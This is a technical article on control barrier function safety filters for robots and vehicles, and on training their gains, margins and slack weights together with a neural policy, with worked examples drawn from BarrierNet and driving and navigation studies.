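# Training the parameters of control barrier function safety filters together with the policy

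## What a barrier-function filter computes and which of its numbers can be trained

A safety filter sits between a control policy and the machine it controls. The policy, often a neural network, proposes a nominal action, such as a speed, torque or steering angle. The filter checks this action against a safety condition and, if it fails, replaces it with the nearest action that passes. In a control barrier function filter, the condition comes from a single function of the machine's state, the barrier, which is positive at safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. Researchers have used these filters on cars, drones, walking robots and groups of robots.

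Every barrier-function filter has a few free parameters. One sets how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe region, and another sets how much room to leave for errors in the model. Engineers usually choose them by hand. A newer approach trains them along with the policy by gradient descent on the same task loss, which measures performance and need not include a safety term. This is intended to make the filter interfere less, but parameters chosen for performance may no longer support the mathematical guarantee that was the reason for using a filter.

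### The barrier condition

The theory covers control-affine systems, in which the action enters linearly:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here $x$ is the state (for example, positions and speeds), $u$ is the action, $f(x)$ is the drift of the state under zero action, and $g(x)$ gives the effect of each component of the action. The designer uses a function $h$ to define the safe set $\mathcal C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. For obstacle avoidance, $h$ might be the distance to the obstacle minus some clearance. The set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves, which is the formal meaning of "safe" in the barrier literature.

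Nagumo found in the 1940s that a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point of its boundary. That settles the boundary but gives no guidance about the interior, and a controller that intervenes only at the last instant has to act abruptly. Earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere in the set. This is safe, but it means that a robot may never move closer to an obstacle than it already is. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the requirement to $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is a class-K function: strictly increasing, and zero at zero. The chain rule splits $\dot h$ into a part due to drift, $L_f h = \nabla h \cdot f$, and a part due to the action, $L_g h\,u$ with $L_g h = \nabla h \cdot g$. The barrier condition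 is then

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Far from the boundary, $\alpha(h)$ is large and $h$ may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks with $h$. At $h = 0$ the class-K term $\alpha(h)$ vanishes, the condition reduces to $\dot h \ge 0$, and Nagumo's theorem completes the proof. The proof does not depend on how large $\alpha$ is away from zero, so $\alpha$ can be tuned there. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma > 0$ is the gain.

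*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the invariance theorem. If $h$ is a control barrier function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of $\mathcal C$, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that meets the barrier condition makes $\mathcal C$ forward invariant. (A Lipschitz controller's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state, so it cannot jump.) If $\alpha$ is also defined for negative $h$, the same condition drives the system back toward the safe set after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

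Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption that $h$ is a control barrier function, which means that at every state some available action satisfies the condition. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes candidate barriers from valid ones, which robotics papers often conflate. A candidate barrier only describes the intended safe set, and designers typically derive it from the geometry. A barrier is valid if someone has shown that an allowed action exists at every state of that set under the machine's real actuator limits. Where no such action exists, the filter has no solution and the theorem does not apply. The check involves $\alpha$ as well as $h$, so changing the gain can turn a valid barrier back into a candidate.

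### The filter as a quadratic program

At a fixed state the barrier condition is one linear inequality in $u$, so the permitted actions fill a half-space. Choosing the permitted action nearest to the nominal one, $u_{\text{nom}}$, is therefore a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic cost and linear constraints:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\ \tfrac12\,\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h + L_g h\,u + \alpha(h) \ge 0.$$

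The controller solves this again at every time step. With a single constraint and no actuator limits it needs no solver. Let $r = L_f h + L_g h\,u_{\text{nom}} + \alpha(h)$ be the amount by which the nominal action clears the condition. If $r \ge 0$, the filter passes $u_{\text{nom}}$ through unchanged. If $r < 0$, the constraint is active and the answer is

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} - \frac{r}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,(L_g h)^\top.$$

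The correction points in the direction that raises $h$ fastest per unit of action. It is just long enough to bring the left side of the condition up to zero, because multiplying it by $L_g h$ gives $-r$, the shortfall. The gain enters this formula only through $r$. With several obstacles or with actuator limits, there is generally no such short formula, and a numerical solver computes the correction.

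### A vehicle closing a gap

Take a vehicle heading straight for a wall at distance $d$, and let the action be the rate of change of the gap, $\dot d = u$. A value of $u = -3$ means closing at 3 m/s. With $h = d$ and a linear class-K function the barrier condition is

$$u \ge -\gamma d.$$

Suppose the gap is 4 m and the policy outputs $u = -3$, a closing speed of 3 m/s. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the filter allows at most 2 m/s, so it changes the command to $u = -2$. At $\gamma = 2$ it allows up to 8 m/s and leaves the command unchanged. The filter starts to reduce this command when the gap falls below 6 m at $\gamma = 0.5$, or below 1.5 m at $\gamma = 2$.

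Since $\dot d \ge -\gamma d$ at every moment, the gap shrinks no faster than an exponential:

$$d(t) \ge d_0\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

Shrinking the gap tenfold, from 4 m to 0.4 m, takes at least $\ln 10/\gamma$ seconds, which is 4.6 s at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 1.15 s at $\gamma = 2$. The vehicle would have to start at 8 m/s to do it in 1.15 s. If the policy never commands more than 3 m/s, it takes about 1.5 s at $\gamma = 2$. Both filters are safe because neither lets the gap reach zero, but the minimum time is four times as long at $\gamma = 0.5$.

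This vehicle is unusually easy to keep safe. It can stop instantly, so $u = 0$ is always allowed and every positive gain gives a valid barrier. Kim calls such systems passively safe and points out that many published demonstrations of barrier filters use them, and that even a crude geometric constraint would have prevented collisions in those demonstrations.

### Braking vehicles and high-order barriers

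A real vehicle's controller commands acceleration, not speed. With $\ddot d = u$ (positive $u$ now means braking), the first derivative of $h = d$ depends only on the current speed, so $L_g h = 0$. The barrier condition then does not contain $u$, so at any given state either every action satisfies it or none does.

The number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the action shows up is its relative degree, which is 1 for the speed-controlled vehicle and 2 for the braking one. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle the general case by building the condition in stages, each with its own class-K function. For the braking vehicle with linear functions there are two stages:

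$$\psi_1 = \dot d + k_1 d, \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + k_2\psi_1 \ge 0.$$

The first stage is the old speed limit, $\dot d \ge -k_1 d$, rewritten as a quantity that should stay non-negative. The second treats that quantity as a barrier in its own right. Multiplied out, the condition on the action is

$$u \ge -(k_1 + k_2)\,\dot d - k_1 k_2\,d.$$

When the vehicle is 4 m from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, setting $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ gives the bound $u \ge 0$, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it. With both gains at 2, the bound drops to $u \ge -8$, and the filter would let the vehicle accelerate toward the wall at up to 8 m/s². With $k_1 = 0.5$, the vehicle must brake at 1 m/s² or more whatever $k_2$ is, because $\psi_1$ is zero.

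Setting $k_1 = 0.4$ gives $\psi_1 = -2 + 1.6 = -0.4$, so the vehicle starts outside the region that the theorem covers. Xiao and Belta's result keeps the state inside the intersection of $\{d \ge 0\}$ and $\{\psi_1 \ge 0\}$, provided that it starts there. The second set depends on $k_1$, while $k_2$ only affects motion inside the intersection. For the vehicle to start inside this region, $k_1$ must be at least the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 0.5 here. Ames and colleagues give the same lower bound for the linear version, called exponential control barrier functions, and choose the gains by pole placement, a standard method of linear control design.

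A constraint of relative degree $m$ introduces $m$ class-K functions, each with a shape and a gain to choose. *TTCBF* (2026) treats this growth as a design problem and proposes a construction that uses one class-K function for any relative degree.

### The numbers open to training

A fuller version of the filter, for a first-order barrier, has room for all the quantities that the literature tunes:

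$$\min_{u,\,\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12\,(u - u_{\text{nom}})^\top G\,(u - u_{\text{nom}}) + \tfrac12\,w\,\varepsilon^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h + L_g h\,u + \gamma h \ge m - \varepsilon.$$

| Number | Role | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $\gamma$ (or $k_1, k_2, \dots$) | Scales the class-K function | Faster approach to the boundary, later intervention |
| Margin $m$ | Tightens the condition against disturbance, model error or the time between control steps | Earlier intervention, more distance kept |
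| Slack weight $w$ | Prices a violation $\varepsilon$ of the safety condition | Smaller violations |
| Weight matrix $G$ | Defines "nearest" in the objective | Less change to the heavily weighted components of the action |

The margin and the gain have opposite effects on how far from the wall the vehicle stops. In the closing-gap example, a constant margin changes the limit to $u \ge m - \gamma d$, which brings the vehicle to rest at a gap of $m/\gamma$. A margin of 0.2 m/s holds it 0.4 m from the wall at $\gamma = 0.5$ but only 0.1 m at $\gamma = 2$. With this margin, an unmodelled push of up to 0.2 m/s toward the wall cannot cause a collision. A designer can also set the margin from data. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns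 an uncertainty along with each prediction, to the unknown part of the dynamics. It sets the margin to a chosen multiple of that uncertainty, where a multiple of 2 corresponds to 95% confidence.

Slack is included because a hard constraint can make the program infeasible, leaving it with no solution. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists feasibility and deadlock as the open problems of hard barrier filters in reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and reward). In the one-dimensional example, at 4 m and $\gamma = 0.5$, a command of $-3$ misses the limit by 1 m/s. The program above corrects a fraction $w/(1+w)$ of this shortfall and leaves $1/(1+w)$ as violation. At $w = 1$ the filter outputs $-2.5$, and at $w = 99$ it outputs $-2.01$. With a quadratic penalty, any finite weight therefore leaves some violation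 whenever the constraint is active, even when a fully safe action is available. Cheng and colleagues penalize slack linearly, with a weight as large as $10^{12}$. They also prove that if slack is unavoidable but never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the system stays in the larger set $h \ge -\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is their discrete-time gain, the fraction of $h$ that the system may lose in one step.

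The weight matrix $G$ matters only when the action has more than one component. With a single input, it cancels out of the closed form because the filter can correct in only one direction. If two inputs raise $h$ equally, their weights are 1 and 3, and the shortfall is 1, the filter puts 0.75 of the correction on the input with weight 1 and 0.25 on the input with weight 3. A car's filter could use such weights to favor braking over swerving. As long as $G$ is positive definite, it affects only which permitted action the filter picks, not which actions are permitted.

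Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, train the gain and the weight matrix together with a linear nominal controller, and hold $h$ fixed. They do this mainly because a filter can keep a system safe but still make it behave badly, rather than to adjust the speed of approach. For instance, the filter can create a resting point beside an obstacle where the vehicle stops and stays. Both the filter's parameters and the nominal controller affect whether this happens.

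The word "penalty" has two meanings in these papers. Xiao and Belta use it for the positive multipliers $p_i$ on the class-K functions, which are gains. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), described in detail in the next section, also uses it for gains, and computes its "penalty functions" with a neural network. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), however, the "stability-relaxation penalty" is a slack weight. A larger gain loosens the safety condition, while a larger slack weight more strictly enforces whichever condition carries the slack, which need not be the safety condition. In the 2026 paper, as in a well-known controller that Ames and colleagues describe, the slack is on a separate requirement that the system converge to its target, and the barrier condition remains a hard constraint.

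### Hand-set values in the first learning systems

These numbers are hard to choose by hand because an error in either direction causes problems. Kim describes this trade-off for the class-K function. A steep function lets the robot approach an obstacle fast, but the robot then needs a hard correction at the last moment, perhaps harder than its actuators can deliver. With a shallow function, the correction is mild, but the robot stops well short of obstacles it could have passed. This second fault, forbidding actions that would have been safe, is called conservatism.

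Xiao and Belta simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another at 13.89 m/s, with a required distance of 10 m, and varied the shape and gain of the class-K functions. With linear functions and a gain of 1, the gap after 20 seconds was less than a millimetre over the required distance. With quadratic functions and a gain of 0.02, small enough to respect the braking limit, the gap was still 13 m larger. A version with a square-root function and a gain of 1 was active from the start, and the car never reached its desired speed; doubling the gain fixed this. All of these settings kept the required distance, so the safety requirement alone is no reason to prefer one of them.

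A designer may also have to make many such choices at once. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* lists seven design parameters for one controller. A fixed value also has to serve every state and every policy. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that hand-tuned, fixed parameters keep filters from adapting to the underlying controller and make them too conservative. They instead learn the parameters jointly with the controller, starting from a barrier already known to be valid.

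The first filters for reinforcement learning did not train their own parameters with the policy. In the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, training updates the policy, the dynamics model, and a network that imitates the filter's past corrections. The margin shrinks as the model improves, but the gain and the slack weight stay fixed at the values the designer chose. In a test where the pendulum model had 40% errors in mass and length, neither of their two filtered learners left the permitted range of one radian either side of upright during training, while the same algorithms without a filter went far outside it. By the last iteration the filter had stopped intervening, because the policy had learned to stay within the limits that the fixed gain defined.

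Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) made the filter differentiable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They were concerned that an ordinary learner treats the filter as part of the environment, and that the filter's output changes sharply near unsafe states, where learning is hardest. They therefore computed the training losses on the filtered action and passed gradients back through the quadratic program to update the policy and the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The class-K function and the slack weight stayed fixed, although the same calculation could have supplied gradients for them. Xiao and colleagues objected that the parameters of a similar differentiable filter from 2020 were not trainable, which could limit what the whole system learned.

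## How a trainable filter is built and taught by imitation

BarrierNet, which Xiao, Hasani and colleagues introduced in 2021, made the filter's parameters outputs of a neural network. The network reads an observation $z$, which may be a list of positions and speeds, a laser scan or a camera image, and outputs a nominal action and a set of positive gains. Both enter a quadratic program, and the robot carries out the solution. During training, an expert controller supplies the right action for each observation. The loss measures how far the program's solution is from the expert's action, and its gradient flows back through the program to the nominal action and the gains.

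### Gains that depend on the observation

The starting point is the high-order barrier. BarrierNet multiplies the class-K function $\alpha_i$ of each stage by a network output $p_i(z)$:

$$\psi_0 = h(x), \qquad \psi_i(x,z) = \dot\psi_{i-1}(x,z) + p_i(z)\,\alpha_i\big(\psi_{i-1}(x,z)\big), \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The filter enforces $\psi_m \ge 0$, where $m$ is the relative degree. For the braking vehicle, $p_1(z)$ and $p_2(z)$ replace the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the filter can allow a faster approach in some situations than in others.

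The output layer has to keep every $p_i$ positive. At $p_i = 0$, a first-order condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$, which forbids any approach to the safety boundary. A negative value would be stricter, because $h$ would then have to grow. The gains also have to vary smoothly. The second stage differentiates $\psi_1$, which contains $p_1(z)$, so a jump in $p_1$ would leave that derivative undefined. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires each $p_i$ to be continuously differentiable. A sigmoid scaled to a chosen positive range meets both requirements. A rectified linear unit meets neither, because it has a kink and outputs zero for every negative input. Even with smooth gains, the program omits the term for the change of $p_1$ over time, and this omission matters for the safety theorem.

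The complete layer solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\ \tfrac12\,u^\top H(z)\,u + F(z)^\top u$$

subject to one high-order condition per safety constraint and to the actuator limits. This is the filter of the previous section in different notation. Multiplying out $\tfrac12(u-u_{\text{nom}})^\top G\,(u-u_{\text{nom}})$ and dropping the constant gives $H = G$ and $F = -G\,u_{\text{nom}}$. The network can thus set the nominal action, the weight matrix and the gains. A designer can also train any of them as a single number that ignores the observation. Xiao and colleagues considered training the exponents of power-type class-K functions as well, but warn that this may make the system less stable, since the functions react more sharply to their exponents than to their coefficients.

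*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a method that used varying gains before BarrierNet. Constant multipliers can help keep the program feasible, but they may fail when actuator limits change over time or the dynamics are noisy, so the method replaces them with functions. The designer must then invent auxiliary dynamics for each multiplier, which is hard to do well, whereas BarrierNet gets the same flexibility from data.

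*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) introduced a similar layer two months after BarrierNet. It embeds an exponential barrier filter in a network so that the filter can work in new environments without retuning the class-K function by hand. The tests used double and quadruple integrators, simple point-mass models in which the action sets the second or fourth derivative of position.

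### How the gradient passes through the program

The solution of a quadratic program satisfies a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which link the action, the parameters and one multiplier per constraint. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system, which can be solved to find how the action changes when any parameter changes slightly. Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter built this calculation into a neural-network layer called OptNet in 2017, and BarrierNet relies on it.

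Training requires solving one such program for every example in every batch, so the choice of solver affects whether training is practical. Vo (2026), in *Learned Control Barrier Function For Reactive Navigation in Unknown Environments*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, timed three libraries on 200 batches of 256 programs each. OptNet's own solver took 18.1 seconds on a GPU, and CVXPYLayers, a more general library, took 20.2 seconds on a CPU. BoxOSQP, a newer solver that also runs on GPUs, took 3.4 seconds.

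### Merging traffic and a round obstacle

BarrierNet's first test was a traffic merge, with a required headway of 1.8 s to the vehicle in front. Headway is the gap divided by the following vehicle's speed. Write $D$ for the gap, $v$ for the vehicle's speed, $v_p$ for the speed of the vehicle ahead and $u$ for the acceleration. The barrier is $h = D - 1.8\,v$, and its derivative already contains the acceleration, so one gain is enough:

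$$u \le \frac{v_p - v + p(z)\,(D - 1.8\,v)}{1.8}.$$

When both vehicles drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the headway is 2 s and $h = 4$. The filter then limits acceleration to 0.44 m/s² at $p = 0.2$ and 2.2 m/s² at $p = 1$. At a gap of 36 m, the headway is 1.8 s and the following vehicle may not accelerate, whatever the gain $p$.

The researchers trained ten models and compared BarrierNet with an unfiltered network and with a filter whose parameters stayed fixed. An unfiltered network only approximates the expert, and its errors can take the vehicle below the safety limit. The fixed filter prevents this, but it uses the same parameters in every traffic situation.

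BarrierNet's headway also dipped below 1.8 s when the expert drove right on the safety boundary. The filter recomputes its action only at discrete time steps, so the headway can drop slightly between steps. An expert that drives on the limit teaches the network to do the same, without the margin for such errors that a more cautious expert would leave. The quality of the demonstrations therefore affected safety even with the filter in place.

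In the second test, a robot had to steer around a round obstacle in the plane. The researchers trained the networks on 100 trajectories past an obstacle with a radius of 6 m, then tested them on larger obstacles, which separates what the network has learned from what the filter computes. A new radius enters the barrier $h$ directly, so a filter responds to it immediately, whereas an unfiltered network has only learned paths that suit a radius of 6 m. A filter with fixed parameters also responds, but it tends to keep the robot farther from the obstacle than the expert would.

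The learned gain falls as the safety condition becomes active. While the condition is inactive, the gain has no effect on the action, and a high value only keeps the filter from intervening. Once the condition is active, the gain determines how hard the robot brakes or turns, and a lower value makes the approach more gradual.

The journal version (Xiao, Wang and Hasani, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, 2023) covers the merge and navigation in two and three dimensions. It adds driving from camera images, in simulation and on a real car.

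### Driving from camera images

In the tests so far, the filter was given the positions of the robot and the obstacle. A car with a camera has to estimate them from images, so the barrier is only as accurate as those estimates. The 2022 driving system takes a front-view image and estimates the car's speed, steering angle, heading error and distance from the lane centre, along with the obstacle's position. The network differentiates the speed and steering estimates to get a reference action, and also predicts the gains. The quadratic program then outputs an acceleration and a steering rate.

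The loss compares the output with the expert's action and each intermediate estimate with its true value. Xiao and colleagues added the terms for the intermediate estimates because acceleration and steering rate are hard to learn from images alone, since the same view can require different actions at different speeds. These terms let the system learn from a limited dataset, and they give the filter the state estimates it needs.

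The expert was a nonlinear model predictive controller with access to the true state. It plans 20 time steps ahead by numerical optimisation, which is slow, but it could run offline. The researchers started with about two hours of real driving and used VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded ones, to add lane-following and obstacle-avoidance scenes. The training set grew to about 400,000 images.

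A network has a fixed number of outputs but the number of obstacles on a road varies, so the researchers set a maximum number of obstacles and cover each one with a disk that the car's centre must not enter. They place spare disks beside the road, where the disks keep the car from leaving it. The measured tests used one obstacle and two simple lane barriers, one for each side.

The program can become infeasible during training when a safety condition conflicts with the actuator limits, so Xiao and colleagues relax or remove the limits and restore them for testing. They rely on the expert's actions respecting every limit, so a network that has converged to those actions should respect the limits too. They acknowledge that this can fail on inputs unlike the training data.

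The simulated obstacle tests gave these results:

| Model | Crash rate | Smallest clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a filter | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Network with the trained filter | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Trained filter with the true state | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The filter cut the crash rate by about half, and using the true state removed nearly nine-tenths of the remaining crashes, so most of those came from perception errors. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most harmful, since that estimate roughly indicates whether the obstacle is to the left or right of the car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the last 3% may come from differences between the modelled and simulated dynamics, and from violations between time steps.

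These figures show the effect of adding a filter to a driving network, but not the separate effect of training the filter's gains, because the comparison did not include a filter with fixed gains. The lane-keeping test has the same limit. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the model with lane barriers strayed more than a metre from the lane centre less often than the model without them.

Xiao and colleagues also plotted the gains of two separately trained models as the car passed an obstacle. Both pairs of gains changed near the obstacle and settled again afterwards, but they followed different curves. Xiao and colleagues present this difference as flexibility, but it also means that the data did not determine the gains. The obstacle condition has two stages, and an expert action at one state gives at most one equation relating $p_1$ and $p_2$. For the braking vehicle 4 m from the wall and closing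 at 2 m/s, gains of 1 and 1 give the bound $u \ge 0$, and so do gains of 2 and 2/3. A learned gain therefore does not measure how much caution the situation requires.

The team then ran the models on a full-size Lexus at a snow-covered rural test site. For safety, they used mostly virtual obstacles inserted into the camera view, and a few parked vehicles. In one run, both networks avoided the obstacle, but the filtered one left more room. In another, the unfiltered network's action would not have avoided the car ahead, and the filter corrected that action. Without the lane barriers, the car was more likely to leave the road on sharp, icy turns. These were side-by-side demonstrations, with too few runs to estimate a crash rate.

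### Filters that read a laser scanner

A LiDAR scanner measures distances to surrounding objects directly, which avoids much of the camera's difficulty. Xiao, Allen and Rus (2023), in *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions*, trained a filter for highway overtaking using 100 distance readings around the car. Their vehicle model contains the tangent of the steering angle, so the barrier condition is not linear in the action and the filter is no longer a quadratic program. They differentiated the condition once more to make it linear in the action's rate of change, and the network and filter choose that rate instead of the action.

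The expert was again a model predictive controller, and the training set held 200 ten-second trajectories. Imitation is attractive here because the trained model is much faster than the expert. The expert took 1.235 s to compute each action, far longer than the 0.1 s between trajectory points, while the trained model took 0.038 s or 0.006 s, depending on the numerical solver.

Xiao and colleagues tested 100 overtaking scenarios with heavy noise on the scanner readings. They recorded the smallest barrier value in each run, which is negative if the car entered the forbidden disk around the other vehicle. The average was 4.8 for the expert, −42.4 for the unfiltered network and 1.3 for the network with the trained filter. The lowest value in any run with the trained filter was 0.7, so the car never entered the disk, though on average it passed closer than the expert it was trained to imitate.

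Vo's thesis applies the design to a small wheeled robot in cluttered rooms. A network takes as input the relative position of the goal, the robot's motion and a short history of LiDAR scans. It predicts a sequence of commands for forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, along with two filter parameters, a gain between 0.1 and 10 and a geometric offset $l$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The filter corrects the first command of the sequence before the robot executes it.

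The offset solves a problem with steering. If $h$ measures the distance from the robot's centre to an obstacle, its first derivative contains the forward speed but not the turning rate, so a first-order filter could only brake. Vo instead measures the distance from a point that lies $l$ ahead of the centre. Turning the robot swings this point sideways at speed $l\,\omega$, and the barrier condition now contains both commands. For an obstacle point at $o$ in the robot's own frame, with $e_1$ the forward direction, $R$ the required distance and $\gamma$ the gain, the condition is

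$$2\,(l\,e_1 - o)^\top \begin{bmatrix} v \\ l\,\omega \end{bmatrix} \ge -\gamma\,\big(\|l\,e_1 - o\|^2 - R^2\big).$$

A larger offset gives the turning rate more influence, so the filter corrects more by steering and less by braking. It also requires more space, because $R$ must be at least the sum of the obstacle's radius, the robot's radius and $l$. The offset is part of the barrier $h$, so this network changes the shape of the safe set as well as the permitted speed of approach, whereas BarrierNet's gains do not change $h$.

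Vo collected the training data by recording human demonstrations on the real robot. The loss compares the filtered commands with the human's. Because the demonstrations contained far more obstacle avoidance than precise arrival at a target, Vo added a second term, with half the weight, that rewards progress toward the goal. A gate reduces this term in tight spaces. To compute the gate, the program also filters the command of a simple goal-seeking controller, and the more the filter has to change that command, the more the gate reduces the goal term.

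Vo's experiments include two baselines with fixed filter parameters, one that filters a target-tracking controller and one that filters a neural policy's output. In laboratory layouts outside the training data, the gain and the offset adapted consistently to nearby obstacles. Vo reports better navigation in narrow passages and U-shaped layouts, and less dependence on any one hand-tuned setting. However, the program contains a slack variable with a quadratic penalty, so the safety condition is not a hard constraint.

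### What the filter learns from its expert

A filter trained by imitation learns its gain from the moments when it intervenes. Suppose the merging vehicle from the earlier example is at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the expert accelerates at 1 m/s², and the network's reference action is 1.5 m/s². With a gain of 0.2, the filter cuts the action to 0.44 m/s², below the expert's, so minimizing the loss raises the gain. A gain of 0.6 allows 1.33 m/s², which is more than the expert's, so the gain falls. Both corrections move the gain toward 0.45, where the filter's limit equals the expert's acceleration and the filter is about as cautious as the expert.

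At a gain of 1, the limit is 2.2 m/s² and the filter does nothing. All of the gradient then goes to the reference action, which moves toward 1 m/s². A network that copies the expert perfectly through its reference action alone would give the gains no training signal. With a single input, the loss trains only the gain when the condition is active and only the reference action when it is not. With several inputs, the reference action still receives some gradient while the filter intervenes, in the directions that do not affect the barrier.

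When a filter is trained by imitation, its safety behavior depends on the expert's habits. If a human demonstrator stays far from every box, the loss favors low gains or a cautious reference action, even where the robot could pass closer. An expert that operates right at the safety limit produces gains that leave no margin, as the dips in headway in the merging test showed. The imitation loss doesn't penalize either fault because it measures only the distance between the filter's action and the expert's.

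The robot also matches the expert less closely in operation than in training. A small error in one action takes it to a slightly different state, where the next error adds to the first, and it may soon be somewhere the expert never went. For this reason, both the camera and the overtaking studies treat error on recorded data as a poor measure of a driving policy and test the models in closed loop. In unfamiliar states the gains are extrapolations, like the network's other outputs. In the overtaking test, the trained car drifted closer to the other vehicle than its expert had, and the filter prevented a collision. The filter would not have corrected the car for keeping too far away.

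Joint training also has practical drawbacks. Xiao, Allen and Rus found that the barrier layer makes a network harder to train. For difficult tasks, they suggest first training the network without the filter, then training the filter with everything else fixed. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics, then an imitation policy, then the barrier, and freezes each part before starting the next. Engineers can then check each part against its own measurable criterion, and the training objectives do not compete. However, the policy never learns to work with the filter that will correct it.

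Other researchers kept the joint training but replaced the expert's demonstrations with a score for the controller's behavior. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) trains a controller for tasks written in a formal language of timed requirements. It simulates the filtered controller on a model of the system, scores the whole trajectory, and backpropagates the score's gradient through the quadratic program to the gains, which determine how cautious the filter is.

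## Which way the task loss pushes gains, margins and slack weights

When a performance score replaces the expert, the gradient of that score determines whether training makes the filter stricter or looser. For a single active constraint, the direction follows from the closed form of the quadratic program. Write $a = (L_g h)^\top$ for the direction in which the action raises $h$ fastest, and keep $r = L_f h + a^\top u_{\text{nom}} + \gamma h$, which is negative whenever the filter intervenes. The filtered action is

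$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} - \frac{r}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

The derivatives below are calculated directly from this formula and are not published results. *Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) obtain such derivatives numerically by differentiating through the program, as BarrierNet does. This method also works with several constraints. Chen and colleagues keep the closed form even with several obstacles by merging all the barriers into one smooth function.

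### The gain

The gain enters only through $r$, and $\partial r/\partial\gamma = h$, so

$$\frac{du^*}{d\gamma} = -\frac{h}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

Inside the safe set, a larger gain therefore moves the filtered action against $a$, back toward the nominal action. Take the loss $\tfrac12\|u^* - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$, which equals $r^2/(2\|a\|^2)$. Its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $r h/\|a\|^2$, which is negative while the filter intervenes, so gradient descent raises the gain. Any convex loss on the action with its minimum at the nominal action gives the same sign. For a general task loss $J$, the gain rises if $a^\top \nabla_{u^*} J > 0$, that is, if an action that lets $h$ fall faster would lower $J$.

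In the closing-gap example, suppose the vehicle is 2 m from the wall, the nominal command is $-3$ m/s and the gain is 1. The filter allows 2 m/s, so $r = -1$ and $u^* = -2$. The derivatives of the action and the loss with respect to the gain are both $-2$. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises the gain from 1 to 1.2, then to 1.32, and on toward 1.5, where the limit is 3 m/s and the filter stops intervening.

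As in imitation training, states where the filter is inactive contribute nothing to the gain's gradient. Neither do states on the boundary, because $h = 0$ there. Outside the safe set $h$ is negative, so the gradient's sign reverses. A larger gain then forces a faster return to the set, so a loss that is lowest at the nominal action lowers the gain.

For the filter to stop intervening, the gain must reach 1.5 at 2 m, 3 at 1 m and 6 at 0.5 m. If one gain is trained on states spread evenly over the whole gap, with the same nominal command everywhere, the upward push from a state at distance $d$ is $d(3 - \gamma d)$, which is strongest at half the distance where the filter begins to intervene. Summed over all distances, the push is $4.5/\gamma^2$. It falls from 4.5 at a gain of 1 to 0.045 at a gain of 10 but never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising throughout training unless the policy learns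 to slow down by itself or the loss contains another term.

The form of the loss can also stop it from pushing the gain further. Miao and colleagues train on a Lyapunov loss with no safety term, which is positive only while the system converges on its target more slowly than a chosen rate $\kappa$. If the closing-gap vehicle's target were the wall itself and the loss used $V = d^2/2$, the loss from states where the filter intervenes would drop to zero at $\gamma = \kappa/2$, and the gain would stay there. Their own experiment used a wheeled robot and an obstacle, and the learned gain was 13.38. Chen and colleagues also use a loss without a safety term, and they constrain the gain only to be positive.

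*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) changes the same parameters while the system runs, using an explicit rule instead of a task loss. The purpose is similarly to keep trajectories closer to a nominal reference, but the rule can make the filter either more conservative or less.

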